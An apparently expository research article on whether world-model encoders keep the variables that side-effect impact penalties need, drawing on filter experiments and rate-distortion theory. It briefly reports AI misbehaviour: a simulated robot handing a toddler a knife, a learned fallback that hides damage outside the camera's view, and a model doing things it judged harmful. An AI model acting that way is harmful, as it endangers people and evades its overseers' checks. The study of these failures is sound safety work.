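# Whether Larger World Models or Natural Abstractions Preserve the Variables That Matter for Side Effects

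## Side effects, world models and the question at issue

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an agent makes to the world although its task did not call for it. For example, a household robot rewarded for carrying laundry to the washing machine still earns its full reward if it takes the shortest route and breaks a vase on the way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses a similar example and argues that an objective about one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimises it may cause major disruption elsewhere for even a tiny gain at the task.

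One remedy is an impact penalty, which designers subtract from the agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world, by some measure. The penalty need not mention vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast the vase with an omelette. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a rule against all irreversible change would forbid the task itself. A penalty of the right size would be smaller than the reward for making the omelette, but large enough to deter a robot from breaking a vase to save a few seconds.

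To apply such a penalty, the robot needs a description of the world in which to measure change. Its world model provides one. This is a learned model that predicts how the environment will change, usually given the agent's actions. Home robots with world models are already on sale. In January, 1X (2026) gave one to its household robot NEO. A video model generates images of the actions that would fulfil a request, and a second component turns the images into movements.

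How well a robot's controller grasps its surroundings bears directly on safety. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios, both as text and in control of a simulated robot. In text the models were nearly always harmless. In control of the robot they often failed to understand their environment, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. (The scenarios were there to provoke failures, so the rate is no guide to ordinary use.)

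### The penalised reward

Many world models do not work on camera images directly. An encoder, which is a learned function, first turns each observation into a smaller internal description, the latent state, and the model makes its predictions about latent states. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization for Latent World Models*, write the arrangement in two equations. With $x_t$ for the observation at time $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $z_t$ for the latent state,

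$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(x_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t).$$

The hat marks a prediction. Training adjusts both functions until the predicted latent state is close to the one the encoder produces from the next observation.

An agent with such a model can measure its impact as a distance between latent states. Its reward becomes

$$R_{\text{pen}}(s_t,a_t) = R(s_t,a_t) - \lambda \, d(z_{t+1}, z'_{t+1}).$$

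Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $R$ is the task reward, $z_{t+1}$ is the latent state the agent reaches, and $z'_{t+1}$ is a baseline, for instance the latent state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The function $d$ measures how far apart $z_{t+1}$ and $z'_{t+1}$ are, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, find that most proposals in the literature fit this general form, with world states in place of latent states.

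Much of that literature concerns the baseline, the state that the agent's effects are measured against. If the agent compares the present with the state of the world when it was switched on, it has a reason to prevent or undo changes that other people make. In one test case from Krakovna and colleagues, the penalised agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry person can eat it. If the agent instead compares the present with a world in which it never acted, it may rescue a vase from the belt, collect the reward and put the vase back to be smashed, since the vase would have broken without the agent's help. These problems arise even for an agent that knows the complete state of the world, as the agents in those experiments did. They operated in small grids whose every state the program could enumerate, so no variable could be missing from the description.

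A robot in a house has no such list of states. *Low-impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, points out that any real agent will compute its impact in its own imperfect world model, and that little has been written about what follows from this. It ranks the problem as no less important than the choice of baseline or of distance.

### What the encoder merges, no penalty can separate

Write $e(s)$ for the latent state that results when the world is in state $s$. The camera turns $s$ into an observation, and the encoder turns the observation into $e(s)$; detail can vanish at either step. Now let the vase stand intact in state $s_1$ and lie in pieces in state $s_2$, with everything else equal, and suppose that $e(s_1) = e(s_2)$. Any penalty that the agent computes from the latent state has the form

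$$P(s) = f(e(s), c),$$

where $c$ stands for whatever else enters the calculation, such as the baseline, and is the same in both cases. Then

$$P(s_1) = f(e(s_1), c) = f(e(s_2), c) = P(s_2),$$

and $\lambda P(s_1) - \lambda P(s_2) = 0$ for every value of $\lambda$. The proof uses nothing about $f$. It holds for a plain distance, for a count of the states that the agent can still reach, and for attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals, so long as the agent computes these quantities from the latent state.

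Suppose the robot loses one point per second, the route through the table takes 20 seconds, the route around it takes 25, and the penalty counts only at the end of the trip. If the encoder distinguishes a broken vase from an intact one, and a broken vase lies at distance 1 from the baseline, the robot scores $-20 - \lambda$ for going through and $-25$ for going around, so it goes around when $\lambda$ is above 5. If the encoder maps both vase states to the same representation, both routes carry the same penalty $p$ before weighting, and the scores are $-20 - \lambda p$ and $-25 - \lambda p$. Going through then scores five points higher for any $\lambda$, so increasing the weight cannot protect the vase.

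Predicting further ahead inside the model does not help either. The predictor receives the latent state, which is the same for both versions of the room, so it returns the same forecast. A worked example in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups two states, 2a and 2b, although one leads to state 3 and the other to state 4. Once they share a label, only the history could determine which state comes next. Standard constructions average over the grouped states. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, the transitions of an abstract state are a weighted sum of the transitions of the states grouped under it. The household robot may well notice something later, when a shard jams its wheel and the latent states diverge, but the vase will already be broken.

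The result is exact only for an exact merger, and trained encoders more often squeeze states together than fuse them. If $d$ is a true distance, the triangle inequality gives

$$|d(z_1, z') - d(z_2, z')| \le d(z_1, z_2).$$

So if the intact and the broken vase lie $\varepsilon$ apart in latent space, their penalties differ by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. The designer can in principle compensate by raising the weight $\lambda$, which would have to exceed $5/\varepsilon$ in the example above. But the same weight multiplies the penalty on everything the encoder does represent, including the movement of the laundry, so with a weight that large the robot may prefer to stand still.

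In practice, irrelevant visual detail can crowd out even the variables that a task depends on. Chen and colleagues trained a world model on recordings of a simulated robot arm moving a cube, then trained it again after replacing the distant background in each recording with a different photograph, leaving the arm, cube and physics unchanged. The second model's latent states clustered by photograph, and quite different positions of the arm and cube within one recording were grouped tightly together. The share of tasks that the robot completed by planning with the model fell from 74% to 52%. The loss lowered the score because the tasks involved the cube. Losing information about a vase that no task mentions would not lower the score.

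### Why designers do not list what to protect

Designers could list the impact-relevant variables, meaning the features of the world whose change people would want to count as side effects, and make sure that the model tracks each one. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works for a single vase, but point out that the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that designers cannot be sure they have thought of everything. Krakovna and colleagues add that explicit lists can serve an agent in a narrow set of environments, but take a lot of human input and are unlikely to scale to varied environments.

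Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Low impact*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, gives a deeper reason why it is hard to list the side effects an agent should avoid. People divide the world into variables and care about only some of them. Which ones they care about depends on human values, and Yudkowsky thinks no short description captures it because the boundaries are complicated, fragile and partly arbitrary. A list of forbidden effects also permits whatever it omits, so it becomes less adequate as the agent gains the ability to affect new things. Yudkowsky's alternative is an agent that tries to disturb fewer things of any kind. The hope is that "few side effects", unlike "no bad side effects", has a simple core that an agent could learn from a manageable amount of training.

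In an interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Victoria Krakovna said that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of what people want. She cited Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool while crossing a room. The spill matters only if the water was special in some way. The robot's motion is the same either way, so only knowledge of human preferences can distinguish the two cases. In Krakovna's view, one natural place to put that knowledge is the representation over which the agent measures its impact, which brings the problem back to the encoder.

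### The particle-level problem

Yudkowsky's account explains why a world model that leaves nothing out also fails. Suppose an impact penalty counts the variables an agent causally affects, and the model tracks every particle. A twitch of the thumb moves atoms, whose gravity exerts a minute force on atoms at the other side of the galaxy. Every action then affects everything within its reach, so every action has the maximum impact. Because the penalty is the same for every action, it doesn't change how the agent ranks them, and the agent behaves as if it had no penalty.

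Penalizing an agent for the size of the changes it causes works better than penalizing it for their number, but still not well enough. Weather is chaotic, so a small disturbance now can rearrange the whole atmosphere within a year. Since the agent will displace all that air whatever it does, the penalty gives it little reason not to steer a hurricane. Size can also be a misleading measure of harm. In an example from *Low-impact agency*, an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. The death of every human being would count for very little compared with that much displaced mass.

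This failure can appear late, because it worsens as the agent gets better at predicting detail. Arbital's entry describes an agent whose model during training is small, with few causal links, so most actions seem to leave most of the world alone and the penalty works as intended. A more capable successor's model links everything to everything else, and the penalty no longer distinguishes between actions. Lindner and colleagues expect a related result in environments that are highly sensitive to ordinary movement: the agent does nothing unless designers lower the penalty's weight, but the lower weight may no longer prevent real harm.

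Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, therefore merge states on purpose. It matters little, they observe, if the atoms that make up the US president sit slightly to the left of where they would otherwise be. They propose to describe each possible world $w$ by a vector $V_w$ of chosen variables, perhaps billions of them, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same vector count as equivalent. The penalty is then the largest difference that switching the AI on makes to the probability of any such vector:

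$$R = \max_w |P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)|,$$

where $X$ is the event that the AI is switched on. The blindness proved above is here the purpose of the design. It hides the atoms, and it would hide the vase just as thoroughly if none of the billions of variables depended on it.

### Which compression

A useful impact penalty thus needs some compression, and the dispute is over which. Even the case of a spinning fan depends on it: Amodei and colleagues note that the choice of representation and distance could decide whether the fan counts as a constant environment or a constantly changing one. Krakovna's answer, in the AXRP interview, was that the representation should be as coarse as possible while it still captures differences in the human reward function. If $H(s)$ stands for how much people value state $s$, the condition is

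$$e(s_1) = e(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; H(s_1) = H(s_2).$$

A representation can ignore the positions of the molecules in a vase without violating this condition, but one that treats the whole world as a single state violates it as soon as anyone prefers green vases to red ones.

A typical world model is trained to predict, and $H$ appears nowhere in that training. Krakovna hoped that a household assistant trained on tasks that people set would learn to represent objects and their properties anyway, and that designers could define the penalty over those features, but she had not tried it. A reader's comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, an essay on what makes events feel significant to people, makes the stronger claim that any useful agent will give weight to roughly what people find important, and that its representation will supply an impact measure without extra work.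 Lindner and colleagues are more cautious, because an advanced system may revise its own features to predict better, and designers would then have no control over how fine-grained those features are.

Three positions on whether a predictive model will keep what people value are open to test:

- Compression loses valued state: a latent state has finite capacity, meaning a limit on the information it can hold, and a model that spends this capacity on prediction will drop some things people value, an argument that rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, makes precise.
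- Scale recovers it: larger models, trained on more data, come to represent the variables that smaller ones dropped.
- Natural abstractions protect it: some summaries of the world are such that many different kinds of learner would come to use them, and the things people value are among these summaries, so a good predictor will keep them whatever its design.

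## What it means for a variable to survive in a world model

Someone who says that a model "represents" a vase could mean several different things. Before an impact penalty protects the vase, five things normally have to go right:

1. Sensing: the robot's sensors register whether the vase is intact.
2. Encoding: the latent state is different for an intact vase and a broken one.
3. Prediction: from the latent state and a planned action, the model can forecast whether the vase will break.
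4. Penalty: a forecast of a broken vase raises the penalty by a noticeable amount.
5. Action: the higher penalty changes what the robot does.

Any of these can hold while the next one fails, and experiments now illustrate each case. Most of them used safety filters, not impact penalties. A safety filter checks every action that a robot's controller proposes and substitutes a fallback when it predicts that the action will break a stated rule, such as a ban on spills. An impact penalty has no such rule. But a filter built on a world model evaluates actions from the latent state, as the penalty does, so neither can use a variable that is missing from that state.

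### Wax on a hotplate

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with the rule that the wax must not get hotter than 72°C. They trained Dreamer, a widely used type of world model, on 180 recordings of a person steering the arm to lift the pan. One version received only colour images, and another also received infrared images, in which hotter wax looks brighter. The controller only held the pan on the plate, so a safety filter that used the model had to lift it in time. With infrared, the filter succeeded in all 20 trials. With colour images alone, it let the wax overheat in 17 of 20.

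Better labels would not have fixed this, because the colour-only model's input held no reliable sign of temperature. Visibly melted wax is only a rough guide. The researchers used the infrared images to label the recordings as safe or unsafe, and the training signal from those labels reached the encoder, so even the colour-only model was trained on correct labels.

Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, meaning that the observations do not determine whether the robot is breaking the rule right now. Older control systems have a milder version of the problem. When an engineer writes down the state variables by hand, the model includes temperature even if no sensor measures it, and the controller can track how uncertain it is. A learned latent state may not represent temperature at all.

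In a toy simulation from the same study, a vehicle heats up inside a hot zone, but colour images show the scorching only after it leaves. The fallback policy trained on colour images learned to stop inside the zone, where no image would show the damage, while the version with infrared drove out. An agent with an impact penalty over latent states could have a similar incentive to leave damage outside the camera's view.

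### Measuring what the images reveal

To put a number on the gap, Kim and colleagues estimated the mutual information between an observation $X$ and the safety label $Y$:

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains after. Dividing by $H(Y)$ gives a score from 0, when the image carries no information about the label, to 1, when the image determines the label.

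The remaining uncertainty is hard to compute directly, so they trained a linear probe on the encoder's output. If $Q(Y \mid X)$ is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label, then

$$I(Y;X) \ge H(Y) + \mathbb{E}[\log Q(Y \mid X)],$$

because no probe can do better on average than the true probabilities. The score is therefore a minimum. A low value can mean that the camera missed the variable, that the encoder dropped it, or that the probe was too simple to find it. For the wax, the results were:

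| Images | Normalised mutual information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |

Colour looks only a little worse than infrared on plain accuracy because most moments are safe. If one moment in ten is unsafe, a probe that always predicts "safe" is right 90% of the time, but its predictions have zero mutual information with whether the moment is safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe moments, is 0.5.

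The colour-only world model fell below that bar in a test of forecasts 16 steps ahead. One sample in ten was unsafe, and the model was right about 83% of the time, so always answering "safe" would have been more accurate. Most of its errors were false alarms. In one recording it forecast that lifting the pan would overheat the wax, which probably explains why the filter so often left the pan where it was.

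Many variables that matter for side effects are similarly imbalanced. Vases are nearly always intact, so a probe for broken vases could be right 99.9% of the time by always outputting "intact".

### A block in plain view

Wax temperature was mostly absent from the colour images. Encoders also lose information that the camera does capture. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) points out that the difference matters because a second encoder can recover what the first one dropped, but not what the sensors never registered.

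They tested this in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal and a filter checks whether the next action will hit something. The world model received camera images and the ball's position and velocity. The maze also contained a block, which appeared only in the images. The test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other.

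The filter built on the world model's latent state gave both scenes the same answer in all 600 pairs. The two latent states in a pair were typically about 0.001% as far apart as those of dangerous scenes from different pairs. If that larger distance is set to 1, the penalty weight in the laundry example would have to exceed 400,000 to make up for so small a difference. The images did contain the information needed to tell the scenes apart, since a filter built on a separate encoder, trained on the same images but only with safety labels, did so in 86% of pairs. Adding the labels to the world model's own training raised its filter's share only from 0% to 10%. Which variables an encoder keeps depends on its training objective, and the world model's objective (predicting the next latent state and recovering the action) could evidently be met without information about the block.

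The researchers set every filter to let through about 2% of dangerous actions. The filter on the world model's latent state met that target, at 1.8%, but it let through 15.3% of the collisions that the block caused, compared with 2.9% for the filter with its own encoder. A designer who checked only the overall rate, the usual safety statistic, would have approved both filters.

This result comes from one maze and one world model, and other encoders have kept the information their filters needed. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced the kind of filter used on the wax. In that paper, an image-based filter kept a simulated robot safe for 240 of 250 starting states, compared with 246 for a filter with access to the true state.

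### Rice in an opaque bottle

A variable can be in the latent state and still be hard to forecast. In their second experiment, Kim and colleagues had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle was either empty or full of rice, and more than five visible grains counted as a spill. They trained a world model on 650 recordings, half with an empty bottle, and a second version that also received readings from a touch sensor on the gripper.

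Colour images showed the rice almost perfectly once it was on the plate (normalised mutual information of 0.962), but before then they did not show whether there was any rice to spill. Across 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action chunks (short planned sequences of movements) that then caused one. The model with touch made that mistake once. Kim and colleagues call this a prediction gap, meaning that the model can recognise the failure when it happens but cannot reliably predict it.

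Whether sensing or prediction failed here depends on the variable. The camera registers spilled rice but never a full bottle. The touch sensor registers a full bottle but detects spills poorly, scoring only 0.221 on its own, yet adding it made the forecasts much better. So judging sensors by a probe for the harm itself can undervalue a sensor that would help prevent that harm.

A robot that plans by comparing forecasts would assign the same low impact penalty to tilting a full bottle as to tilting an empty one. The penalty would rise only after the rice was on the plate.

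### Two repairs and what they assume

For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a third model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared images. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without infrared input. The mutual-information score stayed low, at 0.15, because no training objective can add information to a colour image. However, the model got better at predicting what lifting the pan does, so the filter learned how to respond even though it could not judge when to. It lifted the pan earlier than the filter with infrared did, and at more varied temperatures. This did no harm here because the robot had no other task. General caution can therefore sometimes compensate for a variable that the robot cannot observe.

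For the rice, they left the model unchanged and recalibrated the filter with a method called conformal prediction. They recorded 50 spills, noted the spill probability the model had forecast before each one, and set the threshold for refusing an action so that only about 12% of spill-causing actions would fall below it and be allowed. This guarantee holds as long as later spills resemble the recorded ones. The colour-only model had underestimated the risk of spills so much that its threshold was 2%, compared with 24% for the model with touch.

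Both filters then let the robot pour from a full bottle in 14% of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, when pouring was harmless, the model with touch allowed it in 60% of trials and the colour-only model in 18%. The colour-only filter compensated for its missing information by refusing most pours, including harmless ones, much as the laundry robot stands still when the penalty weight is very large.

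Each repair relied on knowledge that an impact penalty is supposed to make unnecessary. For the wax, designers had to know that temperature mattered, what the limit was, and that an infrared camera would show it. For the rice, they had to know that spills counted as failures and have 50 recorded examples. Reconstructing extra sensor data alone doesn't require a list of hazards, so a designer could add many sensors during training and hope they cover whatever people turn out to care about. But the filter also needed safety labels, which people can't provide for side effects they haven't thought of.

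### When distance barely registers a variable

Suppose that the model does encode and forecast the vase. A penalty based on latent distance may still hardly respond to it. Let the latent state be $z = (u, \varepsilon v)$, where $v$ is 1 for an intact vase and 0 for a broken one, and $u$ holds everything else. A probe can divide the last coordinate by $\varepsilon$ and recover $v$ exactly, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The squared distance between two latent states, however, is

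$$\|z_1 - z_2\|^2 = \|u_1 - u_2\|^2 + \varepsilon^2 (v_1 - v_2)^2.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, breaking the vase adds 0.0001. Moving the laundry by 0.02 units adds four times as much.

*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) proves the general point, that a decoder can recover a variable perfectly although it adds arbitrarily little to the average squared distance. It also reports the pattern in two trained world models, where probes recovered most of the task-relevant state but distances reflected it poorly. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) found much the same in a simulated pair of rooms. A linear probe read off position almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.99), yet latent distance did not rise steadily with true distance. (Both studies measured encoded frames, not forecasts, but a planner that compares forecasts by the same distance inherits the problem.)

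One fix is to measure the distance between decoded positions, but this again requires someone to name position as what matters. Another fix, which needs no named variable, is to estimate how many time steps separate two frames. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* trained a small network to do this, and the network's estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with true distance, compared with 0.48 for latent distance. However, its estimate is the same whichever frame comes first, so it could not reflect that a vase can break in a second but cannot be mended.

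Distance is sometimes more informative than this. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) examined a world model for a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, changing one thing in each of 4,000 scenes. Moving the block by 16 pixels shifted the latent state by 59% of the usual distance between unrelated scenes. Moving it by 32 pixels shifted the state by 88%, and the shift levelled off beyond that. A penalty on this distance would clearly register a shove, but it would be only slightly larger for carrying the block across the scene than for moving it 32 pixels. The block also has the advantage of being the object the task is about, which a vase in the background would not have.

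### From knowing to acting

An agent that maximised its penalised reward perfectly would respond to any penalty large enough to outweigh the gain, but real agents can fail to respond. Kim and colleagues say that a filter may learn that it should intervene without learning how. The colour-only wax filter, for example, intervened on average well before the wax reached its limit, but its fallback policy then usually left the pan on the hotplate.

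Household robots that run on language models often have no penalty term, so recognising a hazard helps only if it directly changes the model's plan. In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) placed hazards in simulated kitchens. Given an image and a written description of the scene, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 92.5% of the hazards when asked about them. While doing a chore in the same kitchens, it dealt with only 60.1%. For tripping hazards, the figures were 76.5% and 11.8%. These results come from just 100 examples, but the other ten models also identified more hazards than they dealt with.

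*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) removed perception from the problem by giving models complete descriptions of homes with an average of 96 objects and 12 hazards. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 99.2% of unsafe single actions but completed only 78.19% of long tasks safely. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, for two reasons. The model also flagged 22.7% of safe actions, so part of its high detection rate came from a tendency to label actions unsafe. A plan could also count against the long-task score because it left the task unfinished, even if it did nothing unsafe.

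An earlier benchmark, *IS-Bench* (2025), instead attributes most failures to not noticing the risk, and the more capable models did better when told exactly which hazards to avert. The findings are compatible if a model can spot a hazard when asked but does not look for it during a chore. Outside robotics, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that a model often engaged in conduct that, when asked about it separately, it judged harmful to real people.

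### Heirlooms and this heirloom

A claim about what a model represents may also concern either a type, such as heirlooms, or an instance, such as the brooch in this drawer. Knowledge of types is stored in the model's weights, which training has fixed. The condition of a particular object has to enter the current latent state through the sensors. A language model may explain very well why people treasure heirlooms, while a robot that runs on it throws the brooch away when clearing out the drawer, because nothing in its current latent state distinguishes the brooch from the clutter.

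The kitchen experiments show that a model can know about a type of hazard in general and still miss an instance of it. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro identified every case of appliance misuse when given a written description of the scene, but only 28.6% of cases from the image alone. Its average over all hazards fell from 92.5% to 52.5%, even though its general knowledge of kitchen hazards was the same in both conditions. Conversely, the model in *Spoofing the Latent State* responds to a shift of a few pixels in one particular block, which it could do without any general concept of a block.

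The penalty term $d(z_{t+1}, z'_{t+1})$ responds only to differences between two latent states. The model's concept of an heirloom is the same whether the brooch is safe or lost, so it adds nothing to the penalty unless the latent state also records what happened to the brooch. An impact penalty computed in a large model's representations therefore won't necessarily cover what people value just because the model understands what people value. That inference moves from a claim about types to a claim about instances. The comment quoted earlier, that any useful agent will give weight to roughly what people find important, has the same weakness.

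Conversely, a model that loses an instance may still have the concept. The maze experiment does not show that world models have no notion of an obstacle. Every scene contained exactly one block, so a latent state that recorded only "there is a block" would have been identical for both scenes in a pair, and the test would have counted it as a failure. This also makes the test by Mootz and colleagues a good one for impact penalties. Asking a model about heirlooms tests only the type, whereas testing the instance requires moving or breaking the object and checking whether the latent state changes.

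A brooch and a perfect copy of it look the same to every camera, but one is an heirloom because of its history. A robot could tell them apart only by remembering which was which for as long as both were in the house. The robot can use the same concept of an heirloom in every house, but its memory or latent state also has to hold the condition, location and history of each object in the house where it is working.

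## The argument that finite compression drops valued state

The sceptical argument has four premises:

1. A world model can hold less information than the world contains.
2. Training drops whatever contributes least to the model's training objective.
3. Some of the things people value contribute very little to that objective.
4. An impact penalty computed from the model cannot register a change in what the model has dropped.

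If all four are true, an agent can ruin something people value without raising its penalty. The fourth follows from the proof about merged states if the penalty has no other source of information, so the dispute is about the first three.

### Who holds versions of it

Different writers defend different parts of the argument. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, starts from the fact that a real agent is part of the world it models. An exact model would have to include every detail of the agent, so it would be as big as the agent before it described anything else. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), by Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, proves a related result for agents that run as programs inside a larger computation. One such computation is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that switch on and off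 by fixed rules. Any agent in the grid occupies a finite patch of it, so enlarging the agent never makes it as big as the grid.

Neither work is about side effects. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that such an agent should never stop learning. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) comes closer to the second premise. It argues that every latent state keeps some information and discards the rest, and that what it should keep depends on whether designers want it for prediction, control, memory or something else.

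*The Control Problem* (Remmelt, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the most sweeping version of the argument, that no method can safely contain machinery that keeps learning and maintaining itself. The reason it gives is that a finite set of hardware components cannot measure, let alone model, all of its interactions with a more complex world, which it calls a "fundamental inequality." Forum discussion extends the argument to natural abstractions, claiming that even if a machine could define its goal in terms of these shared summaries, they would contain only a tiny portion of the side effects of its actions, just as the idea of a circle leaves out the exact shape of any real wheel.

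That may well be true, but a tiny portion of an action's effects could still include everything people care about, because nearly all of the effects are shifts in air molecules and the like. The forum argument relies on chaos to answer this, since details too small to measure can grow into large effects. But then some harms are unforeseeable for a model of any size, which is a different problem from training that drops information a model could have kept.

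### How a limited budget divides between variables

Rate-distortion theory gives the second premise an exact form. Take several independent Gaussian variables, with variance $\sigma_i^2$ for variable $i$, and measure the loss by squared error. With no information about a variable, the best guess is its mean, and the expected error is the variance. Each bit spent on the variable cuts the error to a quarter, a rule that TU Berlin's *Gaussian Rate-Distortion and Reverse Waterfilling* writes as

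$$D_i = \sigma_i^2 \, 2^{-2b_i},$$

where $b_i$ is the number of bits. (Fractions of a bit make sense as averages over many observations encoded together.)

Now suppose that the encoder has $B$ bits in total and must make the summed error as small as possible. *SPECTRA* (2026) gives the short derivation. Add a multiplier $\mu$ for the budget, differentiate with respect to $b_i$, and set the result to zero:

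$$-2\ln 2 \; \sigma_i^2 \, 2^{-2b_i} + \mu = 0.$$

The remaining error $\sigma_i^2 2^{-2b_i}$ must therefore be the same for every variable that gets bits. Call this common value $\theta$. Solving for $b_i$ gives $\tfrac12 \log_2(\sigma_i^2/\theta)$, which is negative for any variable whose variance is below $\theta$. Since no variable can have fewer than zero bits, the allocation is

$$b_i = \max\!\left(0, \; \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\theta}\right).$$

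So a variable below the cut-off $\theta$ gets no bits, and the decoder replaces it with its average. Information theorists call this scheme reverse water-filling.

Suppose four variables have variances 16, 4, 1 and 0.25, and 3 bits are available to encode them. The first bit reduces the error most if it goes to the first variable, where it cuts the error from 16 to 4. The first two variables then both have an error of 4, so each gets one of the remaining bits and its error falls to 1. The errors are now 1, 1, 1 and 0.25. A fourth bit would reduce the error by 0.75 on any of the first three variables but by less than 0.19 on the last. The last variable gets nothing until the budget exceeds 6 bits, because it takes 6 bits to bring the errors of the other three down to 0.25.

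| Budget | Cut-off $\theta$ | Variance 16 | Variance 4 | Variance 1 | Variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 bits | 0.25 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 bits | 0.0625 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 bits, errors in the last variable weighted 16 times | 1.59 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

With 3 bits, the compression accounts for 85% of the total variance. A designer couldn't tell from that figure alone that the last variable is lost entirely. If that variable is the vase, the encoder has dropped it only because it varies little.

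Similar cut-offs appear in real networks, even though these are not sets of independent Gaussians. *SPECTRA* deliberately applies the rule to shrink a language model's working memory, dropping the coordinates that vary least. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) analyses variational autoencoders, which learn to compress data into a few noisy latent variables and to reconstruct the data from them. In the linear case, if the network assumes that its observations contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the optimal network scales a component of variance $\lambda_i$ by $\sqrt{\lambda_i - \sigma^2}$, so it learns nothing about components whose variance is below $\sigma^2$. With a noise variance of 1, it would keep the first two variables in the example and ignore the others, as the 3-bit code does. Letting the network learn the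 noise level helps, because it can then attribute less of the data to noise. The linear analysis also helped to predict which latent variables go unused in deep, non-linear autoencoders.

### More capacity or a different objective

The table shows two ways to preserve the last variable. One is to add capacity, which works even if nobody knows that the variable matters. The variable gets nothing until total capacity exceeds 6 bits, and it gets one full bit only at 10 bits, because capacity above 6 bits is split equally among all four variables.

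The other is to change the objective. Multiplying errors in a variable by a weight $w_i$ has the same effect on the allocation as multiplying its variance:

$$b_i = \max\!\left(0, \; \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{w_i \sigma_i^2}{\theta}\right).$$

With a weight of 16, the last variable counts as if its variance were 4. If the cut-off stayed at 1, the variable would get one bit, and the total would be 4 bits. Bringing the total back to 3 bits means raising the cut-off to about 1.59, which leaves the last variable with 0.67 bits. The first two variables each lose a third of a bit, and the total unweighted error rises from 3.25 to 4.27. Weighting can therefore preserve information about the last variable without extra capacity, but it makes the model worse by its original standard, and someone has to know which variable to weight.

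*An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources* (2022) proves a weighted version for when the user wants to recover a hidden state from an observation that depends on it. A recent engineering example comes from satellites, which take more pictures than they can send down. The usual remedy is to run a cloud detector on board and discard cloudy frames. Furutanpey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clear-Weighted Bit Allocation for Satellite Downlinks*, found that such rules threw away more than a fifth of the clear pixels, mostly because the detector mistook clear ground for cloud. They instead trained a compressor with each pixel's error weighted by the probability that the pixel shows clear ground. At equal quality on clear ground, it needed 21% fewer bytes than the same design trained without the weights.

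The satellite carries no cloud detector, but one was needed to train the compressor. If that detector had consistently mistaken snowfields for cloud, the compressor would have learned to neglect snowfields. Protecting household valuables this way would require a detector for valuables, and assigning zero weight to something the detector missed would be worse than using no weighting at all.

Requiring reconstructions to look realistic is a partial exception to the rule that changing the objective requires knowing which variables to preserve. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (Qian, Salehkalaibar et al., 2024) adds this requirement, meaning that reconstructions must follow nearly the same distribution as the originals. Every variable then gets some bits, however little it varies, but the amount can be very small. For the four variables above, with 3 bits and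 perfectly realistic reconstructions, the paper's formula gives the last variable about 0.02 bits, enough to account for roughly 3% of its variance. The decoder has to invent the rest of the variation, so a reconstructed room would contain a realistic vase that is intact or broken more or less at random.

### When the model has to predict

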